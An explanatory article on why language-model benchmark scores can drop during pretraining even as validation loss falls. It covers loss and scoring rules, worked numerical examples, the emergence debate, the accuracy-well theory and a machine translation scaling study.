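# Why benchmark scores can fall during pretraining while validation loss keeps improving

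## What validation loss and benchmark scores measure

Partway through the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, its accuracy on a set of simple arithmetic problems fell from 81% to 0% and then returned to 81.7% (Wen, Wu et al., *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, 2026). Over the same period, the model's average error in predicting text, which pretraining is meant to reduce, looked stable.

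A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and a fixed program called a tokenizer splits the raw text into them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split a web collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, using a vocabulary of 50,257 distinct tokens.

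Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. For each batch of text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually come next, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make those tokens slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million, which works out at well over 600,000 updates in about 45 days. Three quarters of the text came from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code. Pretraining doesn't directly reward arithmetic or question answering, so the model learns them only to the extent that they help it predict text.

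Developers periodically save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can run any test on it and plot the result against the amount of text processed so far. Ettinger and colleagues released all of their checkpoints, which allowed outsiders to find the collapse in arithmetic.

### Validation loss

Developers keep some text out of training to test whether a model predicts text well in general or has only memorized its training data. They compute the validation loss on this held-out text by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token and averaging over all the tokens.

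L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I", the model has three tokens to predict. Suppose it gives 0.20 to "really", 0.50 to "like" and 0.05 to "chocolate". The three terms are 1.61, 0.69 and 3.00, and their mean, the loss, is 1.77. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. One that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, which is roughly where an untrained model starts. Other names for the same quantity are cross-entropy and log-perplexity. (Perplexity itself is e raised to the loss, here about 5.8: the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens.)

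Validation loss is an average over tokens, so it can fall while the model gets worse at predicting some of them. It also depends on the tokenizer and the text used. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token without any change in quality. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore often use bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text.

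Choosing which text to measure loss on is a harder problem. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on books or Wikipedia differed from loss on their own web data by a roughly constant amount, which suggested that loss on one dataset could represent loss on the others. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did not assume this and built Paloma, a benchmark that measures a model's fit to 546 domains of English and code.

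### How a benchmark turns outputs into a score

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule, which affects scores more than one might expect.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a set of school science questions: what is Earth's core mainly composed of, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as the options? Under likelihood scoring, the evaluator puts each option after the question, computes the probability the model assigns it, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. Raw probabilities favor short answers, because a longer answer's probability is a product of more factors. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens or characters, or by comparing it with the answer's log probability without the question. Alternatively, they list the options with letters and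 compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. These choices can change a score substantially. Gu and colleagues found published scores of 60.2 and 78.6 for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, the lower from ranking the full answers and the higher from ranking the letters.

Likelihood scoring depends only on how the model ranks the options by probability. If the correct answer, "iron", gets a probability of 0.02 and the other options get 0.01 each, the model is scored as correct, although its loss on "iron" is high. Some researchers instead compute the loss on the text of the correct answers alone. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues do this in bits per byte in *Signal and Noise* (2025), as do Ettinger and colleagues for their small trial models. This loss varies continuously with the probability of the correct answer, but it doesn't measure whether a wrong answer was more probable.

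In exact-match scoring, the model writes its own answer, and a program marks it right only if it equals the reference answer. Benchmarks of mathematics problems and short factual questions often use this rule. A near miss and nonsense both score zero, as does a correct answer in a format the program fails to recognise. An exact-match score can therefore fall because the model formats its answers differently, even if its underlying ability is unchanged. For translation, where many answers are acceptable, evaluators use graded measures such as BLEU, which rewards word sequences that also occur in a human translation.

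The arithmetic test at the start used likelihood scoring. Wen and colleagues gave the model 32 solved problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asked a question such as 68 − 62. Continuing the sequence gives 33, and doing the subtraction gives 6. The score is the share of 494 such questions on which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the answer that continued the sequence. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 0% means the model consistently favored the sequence. Bad formatting can't explain a score of 0%, because the model didn't have to write anything.

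### Fine-tuning, and loss on whose text

Many studies fine-tune each checkpoint before testing it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task or style of response. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained models on web text, took checkpoints along the way, and fine-tuned each on pairs of sentences in two languages. They plot each checkpoint's translation quality after fine-tuning.

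Two kinds of loss are easy to confuse. The loss on general text like that used in pretraining is often called upstream loss, and the loss on the task's own text, here the reference translations, is called downstream loss. Downstream loss sounds like a measure of task success, but it is still an average over next-token predictions. In some experiments by Isik and colleagues, it kept falling with more pretraining while the quality of the translations fluctuated or got worse.

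The two losses can also move in opposite directions. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) gives a clear example from outside language, applying next-token training to single-cell data. Loss on a broad held-out sample of cells fell throughout the run, while loss on cells from one narrower benchmark fell sharply at first, then rose for the remainder and finished above where it had started. Both losses came from the same model at the same steps, in the same units, so a statement that loss fell is incomplete unless it specifies the data.

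### Why loss became the usual gauge

Validation loss and benchmark scores differ partly in their sampling error. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens, and each token contributes a continuous value to the loss, while each question is scored only as right or wrong. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the sampling error of the loss is tiny even after a generous allowance for that. Loss also changes from the first steps of training, when scores on many benchmarks are still at chance.

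The other part is that loss turned out to be predictable. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) traces hints of this back to 2017. Kaplan and colleagues then showed that when only the size of the model limits it, loss follows a power law in N, the number of weights: L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. For the amount of data the exponent was 0.095, so a doubling multiplies the loss by about 0.94. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of more than 400 models with a formula that became the standard one:

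L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on finite data for a finite time.

The work of Hoffmann and colleagues implied that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they had trained on. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion weights, using the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of benchmarks, including a gain of more than 7 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Choosing the design by loss had produced better task scores, which did much to justify optimising loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues,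 2025) reports a similar result from smaller experiments, in which making better use of a fixed dataset lowered validation loss and improved the average over three standard benchmarks by 9%.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula extrapolates poorly to much larger runs, and there is still no agreed explanation of why loss follows a power law. More important for the relation between loss and ability, the formula has no term for performance on any task. It predicts that loss falls with more data, because B/D^β shrinks as D grows, but whether arithmetic or translation also improves is an empirical question. Performance on such tasks usually improves too, but there are exceptions.

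### Three kinds of fall

"Non-monotonic" means only that a quantity doesn't move in one direction throughout. For benchmark scores the word covers three rather different things.

Checkpoint noise is variation between nearby checkpoints that is not part of a lasting trend. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion weights. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed a model with 13 billion weights and found that most scores rose in the long run but fluctuated along the way. When answers were graded by exact match, many individual questions flipped between right and wrong long after the early phase of training.

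A sustained decline persists over many checkpoints, so stopping later gives a worse model for that task. The decline in translation quality reported by Isik and colleagues is an example. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), which describes a multilingual model for European languages, reports that declines in Polish and English benchmark scores during pretraining typically pointed to problems in the data and seldom reversed. This is a practitioner's observation, not the result of a controlled comparison, but it explains why developers watch benchmarks as well as loss.

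In a collapse followed by recovery, a score drops sharply and then comes back. The arithmetic result for Olmo 3 is a clear example. With 494 questions and an accuracy of 81%, the standard error is below 2 points, so the choice of questions can't explain a fall to zero. Wen and colleagues call this pattern mode-hopping, because the model seems to alternate between following a surface pattern and solving the task.

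Telling these apart requires closely spaced checkpoints before and after the fall. The three in the Olmo 3 case are about 20 billion tokens, or 2,500 updates, apart. The score drops 81 points between the first and second checkpoints and recovers by the third. An evaluation that skipped the second checkpoint would have missed the drop, and one that stopped there could not have shown whether it would last.

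### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

Overfitting is the familiar explanation for a model that gets worse with more training. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) defines it as the point where test loss starts to increase while training loss continues to decrease. It typically happens when a model is trained on the same data many times and begins to fit chance patterns peculiar to that sample.

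Language models do overfit under those conditions. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens. At a fixed model size, validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern with 200 million tokens. They also found that a model with 1.4 billion weights ended with a higher loss than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each. A much stronger penalty on large weights removed that problem.

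In all of these cases validation loss rises, so anyone watching it would see the problem. A noisy, declining or collapsing benchmark score is puzzling because it can occur while validation loss is steady or falling. Repeated training data, the usual cause of overfitting, is also limited or absent. Isik and colleagues never showed a model the same example twice, and they stopped pretraining on Romanian early because the text would have run out. Olmo 3 made about one pass over its training mix. The mix contained the equivalent of about three copies of the code and between four and five of the mathematical web pages, but most of it was deduplicated web text. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that when every batch is new, the smoothed training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. The gap between the two losses that defines overfitting therefore cannot open.

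In the single-cell result, one held-out loss rose while the loss on broad held-out data fell. This suggests a model shifting towards the bulk of its training data and away from a small part of it more than it suggests memorisation.

Benchmark accuracy can also improve while validation loss rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this in ordinary left-to-right models that had begun to overfit. The probability gap between right and wrong answers kept widening, and multiple-choice accuracy depends on that gap. A rise in validation loss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fall in a task score.

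## How a score can fall while loss falls: arithmetic, proofs and constructed cases

Simple arithmetic shows that a change to a model can improve validation loss and still lower multiple-choice accuracy, even though both are calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

A model answers three two-option questions, and its probabilities for each question's options add up to 1. It gets a question right when the correct option has a probability above 0.5.

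| Question | Right answer, earlier checkpoint | Loss | Right answer, later checkpoint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Mean loss | | 1.17 | | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 67% | | 0% | |

Mean loss falls by about a third, while accuracy falls from two questions in three to none. The logarithm is steep near zero, so raising the probability of the right answer to C from 0.10 to 0.45 cuts the loss on C by 1.50 nats, while the loss on A and B rises by only 0.14 nats each. The later model is better in one sense, because it is no longer confidently wrong about C, but that improvement doesn't raise accuracy, which depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability lies.

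A model can also start getting a question wrong when a wrong option overtakes the correct one, even if the correct one has become more probable. In the earlier school science question about Earth's core, "iron" had a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option had 0.01. Suppose that after more training "iron" has risen to 0.04 and "magma" to 0.05. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.91 to 3.22 nats, but under likelihood scoring the model's answer has changed from "iron" to "magma". This can happen in ordinary training because a model that learns that a geological word is likely in that position will raise the probabilities of several such words at once, and the correct one won't necessarily end up highest.

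Perplexity and benchmark accuracy can also rank published models differently. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true statement than to similar false ones. Perplexity and accuracy on this test correlated highly overall, but GPT-J-6B had a slightly better perplexity on Wikipedia text than the much larger OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) and a lower accuracy (53.5% against 57.7%). Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't show that either got worse during training.

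The remaining calculation concerns dilution. If a skill affects a fraction f of the tokens in the validation text, the change in loss is

ΔL = f · Δskill + (1 − f) · Δrest

Suppose the skill affects one token in 10,000 and the loss on those tokens rises by one nat, so that the model's typical probability for the right token drops from 0.60 to 0.22, for example. The validation loss then rises by 0.0001. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the loss of Pythia 160M, a small open model, on a fixed sample of text fell from 2.801 to 2.677 between training steps 5,000 and 10,000, or about 0.000025 per step. At that rate, four steps of general improvement would offset the increase, and nobody looking at the loss curve would notice it.

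### Confident mistakes that barely affect the average

Dilution can also happen within a single answer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a strong version of this for copying a string of bits. Their theorem covers transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with most of the common position encodings, and assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token.

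The proof starts from an earlier continuity result. In a long enough input, changing one bit changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. Suppose the model copies a long string correctly and confidently. If someone flips one bit of the input, the probabilities hardly change, so the model outputs the original string instead of the new one. But only one of the N bits is wrong, and the loss is an average over all N. If the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.0001 and every other bit a probability close to 1, the average loss is about 0.009 nats. As N grows and the model's confidence approaches certainty, the loss approaches zero, even though the copy is wrong and gets an exact-match score of zero.

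Veličković and colleagues tested this on strings of zeros and on the same strings with a final 1. In a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits, the losses on the two strings converged as the strings got longer, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern with more noise. They also proved that the training signal from the miscopied string vanishes in the limit, so more training on such strings would do little to correct the error. The theorem compares two inputs to one model rather than two checkpoints of one run, but it does show that a near-perfect average loss doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

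Their other result needs no long strings. Imagine a model that answers every two-option question with the same confidence c, and is right on a share a of them. Its loss is

L = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

With 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6, the loss is 0.55. If accuracy drops to 80% while confidence rises to 0.8, the loss improves to 0.50. At the new confidence, accuracy could fall to about 76% before the loss exceeded its original value. The loss improves here for almost the opposite reason to the one in the table: the hypothetical model was underconfident in answers it mostly got right, and the gain from higher confidence outweighs the extra errors. For a weak model, the same rise in confidence can increase the loss even though accuracy improves. If accuracy goes from 50% to 60% while confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the loss increases from 0.71 to 0.78.

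Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, checkpoints with lower loss tended to score better, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and score. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to score better, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. This is one toy task, chosen because transformers tend to do poorly on it when inputs are longer than those in training, but the result suggests that loss is a more reliable guide to score when the test resembles the training data.

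A few very bad predictions can also dominate the average loss. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) describes a run in which mean loss rose 60% between the fourth and twelfth passes over the training data, while accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its peak.

### Thresholds and sudden jumps

The debate about the gap between loss and scores began with sudden gains. By 2022, several groups had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed absent in small models but appeared abruptly at some larger size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps.

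Suppose a larger model gives each correct token a steadily higher probability p. If a benchmark requires k tokens in a row to be right, and errors are roughly independent, then

accuracy ≈ pᵏ

For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises exact-match accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens, k(1 − p), falls in equal steps from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The same models therefore seem to acquire a skill suddenly when scored by exact match and gradually when scored by number of errors. The paper acknowledges that the independence assumption is false, but the approximation reproduced the shape of published results.

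Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they kept the models' outputs fixed and counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers. The jumps also disappeared with a larger test set, which was fine-grained enough to show that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that a previous researcher had listed appeared under just two scoring rules, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by scoring them with a threshold they chose.

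This is good evidence that a threshold can produce a jump, but it does less to explain a fall. For any one answer, pᵏ increases whenever p increases, so this formula can't turn an improvement into a decline. It can, however, enlarge an existing decline. If p slips from 0.95 to 0.90 on a 20-token answer, expected accuracy drops from 36% to 12%. The decline itself has to come from averaging over questions or tokens that change differently, as in the table, or from the wrong options.

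### The role of the wrong options

The wrong options are the subject of the follow-up by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They asked why pretraining loss is so predictable from computing power when multiple-choice scores are not, and traced the calculation from one to the other:

1. Start with the log probability of the correct answer to one question.
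2. Exponentiate it to get an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Score the question as right if that share is the largest.

They ran this on five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the value at each stage correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the log-probability stage. Exponentiating does not change a rank correlation. Renormalizing over the listed options cut that share to 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

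The big loss of predictability therefore comes when the calculation starts to include the wrong answers' probabilities, before any threshold is applied. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a four-option question where the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model is right. If one wrong option has more than 0.4, the model is wrong. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases. In their data, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together with more computing power, as in the iron and magma example. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

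These movements don't in general cancel out over a large benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong options affects the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the right option. The average probability on wrong answers is a poor guide to how many questions are that close.

The result also qualifies the 2023 paper by showing that a smooth measure doesn't necessarily track the ability in question. In the 2023 paper, the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, smoothed away the jumps in Google's LaMDA models. In the 2024 data it recovered almost none of the lost correlation, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. It also wouldn't have revealed the fall in the table, where the average squared error improves from 0.41 to 0.28 while accuracy drops to zero.

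It is less clear how much this implies about falls within a single run. Some of the families consisted of finished models of different sizes. Others consisted of checkpoints from one model's training, but only seven for OLMo 7B and 13 for Amber, a model of similar size. A weak correlation over seven points could reflect a lasting decline or just noise. The study identifies where the link between loss and accuracy breaks, but not how often accuracy falls as a result.

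### Replies to the mirage argument

The 2023 paper drew several replies. The 2024 paper cites work by Du and co-workers in which gains on many tasks remained abrupt under continuous measures. It also notes the objection that thresholds may be what matters in use, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit problems. At many model sizes the results formed two clusters, runs that had learned a general method and runs that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found two clusters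 with a small Qwen language model after randomizing its final attention layer and output layer and training it further on news text with 10% MMLU questions. Of 80 such runs, some scored near 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached the 25% expected from guessing or did better. The loss on the answers also split clearly into two groups.

On this account, a curve that plots one run per model size can jump or drop because neighbouring points happen to come from different clusters. On a counting task, average accuracy declined over some ranges of model size. The average among successful runs kept rising, so the decline came from a smaller share of runs succeeding. This explains dips between separately trained models, but it can't by itself explain a dip between two checkpoints of the same model, which share a seed.

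The debate has since settled into a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in the loss on individual examples during single training runs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, largely agrees. Likewise, some collapses in language model checkpoints are visible in the probabilities before anyone applies a threshold.

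### The accuracy well

The examples so far compare two states of a model but don't show whether training would lead from one to the other. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) proved in *The Accuracy Well* that it can. In classifiers that start with very small weights, they found that accuracy often rises quickly, then falls, and recovers only much later.

Accuracy can change while the loss barely moves. A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose the target scores are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and the network outputs 0.0003 for the right class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The classification is correct, but the squared error is almost the same as if the network had output 0 for every class. While the scores are this small, their order can change completely with hardly any effect on the loss.

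The proofs concern linear networks, which multiply the input by one or more matrices of weights and do nothing else. The networks are trained by an idealized gradient descent on the squared error, with infinitely small steps, so the training loss never rises. The weights start as random numbers of typical size σ, and the theorems describe what happens as σ shrinks towards zero and the network then becomes large. However many matrices the network has, their product is a single matrix M. Under the paper's assumptions about the inputs, M has one best value, T, which is the target of training. T is a sum of separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs with a strength sⱼ.

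In a network with two matrices, while all the scores are still tiny, the average size of pattern j in M after time t is proportional to

sinh(2 · sⱼ · t)

For small t this is close to 2sⱼt, so the patterns appear in the right proportions and M is a scaled-down copy of T. Later the function grows exponentially, and the strongest pattern outgrows the others. For two patterns with strengths 2 and 1, the ratio between them in M is about 2 at t = 0.05, which matches T. At t = 3 it is about 400.

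Gusev and colleagues describe the result as three stages. In "target-driven organization", the signal from the training data becomes stronger than the random starting values, and the network classifies as well as T would. In the "degeneracy bottleneck", a few fast-growing patterns become much larger than the others, and accuracy drops to the level possible with those patterns alone. The loss barely changes during these two stages. In "recruitment and recovery", the fast-growing patterns reach their full size, the others catch up, and both loss and accuracy improve.

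A network with only one matrix can't do this. Its path is a straight line:

M(t) = e⁻ᵗ · M(0) + (1 − e⁻ᵗ) · T

Along this line, the gap between the score of the class that T would choose and the score of any other class moves steadily towards a positive value, so once it is positive it stays positive. When the network's answer matches T's, it therefore never changes afterwards, and the network can lose a correct answer only on examples that T gets wrong. If T is right on a share 1 − ε of the training examples, accuracy can never drop by more than ε from an earlier value, and if T is perfect, accuracy never drops. One-matrix and two-matrix networks can represent the same functions here if the hidden layer is wide enough, so the difference between them comes entirely from the path that training takes.

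The most extreme case is a made-up task in which each of p inputs has one correct output, drawn at random from p possibilities. Some outputs belong to several inputs, and many to none. An output shared by n inputs corresponds to a pattern of strength √n, so the network learns popular outputs faster. Gusev and colleagues proved that, as the task and a two-matrix network grow in size, accuracy approaches 100% at one point in training and 0% at a later point. Accuracy collapses because training amplifies leftover randomness from the starting weights along with the popular outputs, until this noise exceeds the weaker, correct signal on almost all the inputs. If the hidden layer is wider than the number of outputs in use, about 63% of p, accuracy eventually returns to 100% and stays there.

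As a control, they considered a task in which every output belongs to exactly one input. All the patterns have equal strength, so none is learned faster than the others. They proved that with two matrices, accuracy on this task rises to 100% without falling. Unequal learning speeds are thus responsible for the collapse in this setting. But networks with three matrices showed a well even on the control task, so unequal speeds can't be the only cause, and the theory doesn't yet cover that case. For three or more matrices, the proofs establish a rise and a bottleneck under certain conditions, but they establish recovery only from specially arranged starting weights.

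Accuracy also may not recover when the network is too small. The study comes closest to a sustained decline in an experiment with 512 inputs, where the random assignment used 328 outputs. Networks with 8 or 64 hidden units reached very high accuracy early, then settled at a much lower level after long training, even though their loss was far lower by then.

Wells also appear in experiments on ordinary image data. They occurred in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer trained to recognize handwritten digits, in all five random seeds tried, and under both cross-entropy and squared error. In a network trained to classify small photographs, accuracy on training and test images fell and recovered together, so overfitting was not the cause.

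These results come from settings very different from language model pretraining. The theorems cover networks without nonlinearities, trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy on one fixed, repeatedly used training set, in the limit as the initial weights approach zero. The early rise and fall happen before the loss leaves its initial plateau, whereas Olmo 3 had long since left that plateau and could already do arithmetic when its score collapsed. Even in the image experiments, the drop was shallower under Adam, which is related to the optimizers that language model developers generally use, and adding a trainable constant to each class score largely removed it. Language models may also learn parts of a solution at different speeds, with the ranking of the answers getting worse in the meantime, but nobody has shown that this mechanism operates in a large language model.

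### The same loss with different abilities

Models with the same pretraining loss can still perform differently on later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for such models in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained their models to fill in a missing word instead of predicting the next one, but calculated the loss the same way.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text, so a small difference in loss could always reflect a real difference in prediction. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own text, including one dataset from an artificial grammar with random rules. Because they knew the rules, they could calculate the true probability of every missing word, and from that the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then tested what each model had learned by training a linear classifier on its internal representations to identify hidden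 grammatical categories in a sentence.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial model had the same architecture and 235 million weights, but Liu and colleagues added a training objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks without affecting the loss. It scored almost 7 points lower on each task. The lookup table is a theoretical construction whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities. It has the best possible loss but the worst results of the three. Loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, while the classifier uses its internal representations, and many different representations can give the same probabilities.

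At nearly equal loss, larger models also did better, by 6.9 points on the grammar data and by 2.0 points on more realistic text sampled from an existing language model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the explanation is flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They proved that, under some regularity conditions, the randomness of training on small batches pushes a model that has reached the minimum loss towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on the later tasks.

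In the ordinary training runs, accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another. The poor results came from deliberate sabotage and from a model that no one would train. The study therefore shows that models with the same loss can differ in ability, but not that normal training tends to produce the less able ones. It is also more relevant to tests that involve further training, such as translation after fine-tuning, than to likelihood scoring, because two models that assign the same probabilities to a benchmark's text must get the same likelihood score on it, whatever their representations.

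The calculations and proofs show that a score can fall while loss improves, even without overfitting or measurement error. They can't show how often this happens, because that depends on how probabilities change when a model trains on trillions of words of natural text. At least one real run fits this description. The loss of Pythia 160M fell at every measured checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000. *Copying Before Suppression* reports that during the same period, the model's accuracy on a simple two-choice language task dropped below chance and then recovered.

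## The translation experiment: more pretraining data, lower loss, worse translations

In the translation study by Isik and colleagues, more pretraining sometimes made a model's translations worse while its loss on the reference translations kept improving. The study first appeared in 2024 with a title about large language models in general. The 2025 version, for the machine learning conference ICLR, is titled *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance in Machine Translation*, which describes the study better because nearly all of the experiments concern translation.

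### The design

The main model was a T5 with 3 billion weights. T5 is a Google design in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder writes the output one token at a time. Isik and colleagues pretrained it on MC4, a multilingual collection of web pages, for up to a million steps. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so a full run used about 131 billion tokens, with no text repeated. Some runs used text in a single language (English, German, French or Romanian). Others mixed English with one of the other languages, usually half and half.

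The researchers then fine-tuned selected checkpoints to translate from English into German, French or Romanian, using data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. For each language, they used the full dataset and two much smaller samples. The French sets had 21 billion, 210 million and 42 million tokens, and the Romanian ones had 312 million, 3 million and 625,000. As a baseline, they trained the same architecture on the translation data without pretraining.

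The paper says fine-tuning lasted 300 steps, or roughly 20 million tokens, but it probably lasted much longer. In 300 steps, the model would see less than half of even the smallest French set, so all three French sets should have given similar results, and they didn't. The appendix also reports that fine-tuning took 5 to 7 hours, while a million steps of pretraining took 15 to 20 hours. At that speed, 300 steps would take less than a minute. If fine-tuning did last much longer, the model went through the small French sets many times.

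### BLEU and COMET

To see how BLEU rewards shared word sequences, suppose the human reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday", and the model writes "a new budget" instead of "the new budget". Seven of its eight words match the reference, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. These shares are the n-gram precisions p₁ to p₄, and BLEU combines them:

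BLEU = brevity penalty · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

In the example, the product is 1/16 and its fourth root is 0.5, so the score is 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. One wrong article halves the score, which is one reason evaluators compute BLEU over a whole test set rather than sentence by sentence. The brevity penalty lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. Without it, a model could get a high score by outputting only the words most likely to be correct.

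BLEU gives no credit for a good translation that uses different words from the reference. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, is meant to fix this by estimating quality from the source sentence, the model's translation and a reference. The two kinds of score can disagree. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024), one English-to-Czech model gained 1.75 points of BLEU over its baseline while its score on a relative of COMET fell slightly. It is therefore useful that Isik and colleagues computed both, along with ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, and found the same pattern in all three.

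### Where the scores rose and where they broke

When the pretraining text included both languages in equal parts, translation scores rose steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, D. Isik and colleagues describe the rise with a new formula, and the loss on the translation data with a familiar one:

f(D) = (log(A · D^α))^β for BLEU, ROUGE or COMET

L(D) = E + A/D^α for loss

The constants were fitted separately for each law and each combination of pretraining and fine-tuning data. The loss formula has the same form as the data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' law. In the score formula, every doubling of D adds the same number of points if β is 1, and fewer points than the previous doubling if β is smaller.

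For the half-English, half-French mixture and the smallest French fine-tuning set, the published constants give a BLEU score of about 27 after 10 billion pretraining tokens and about 35 after 131 billion. With the full 21 billion tokens of translation data, the fitted curve rises by less than 2% over the same range, and the pretrained models did little or no better than the baseline without pretraining. Pretraining helps most when there is little translation data, and the choice of pretraining text also matters most then.

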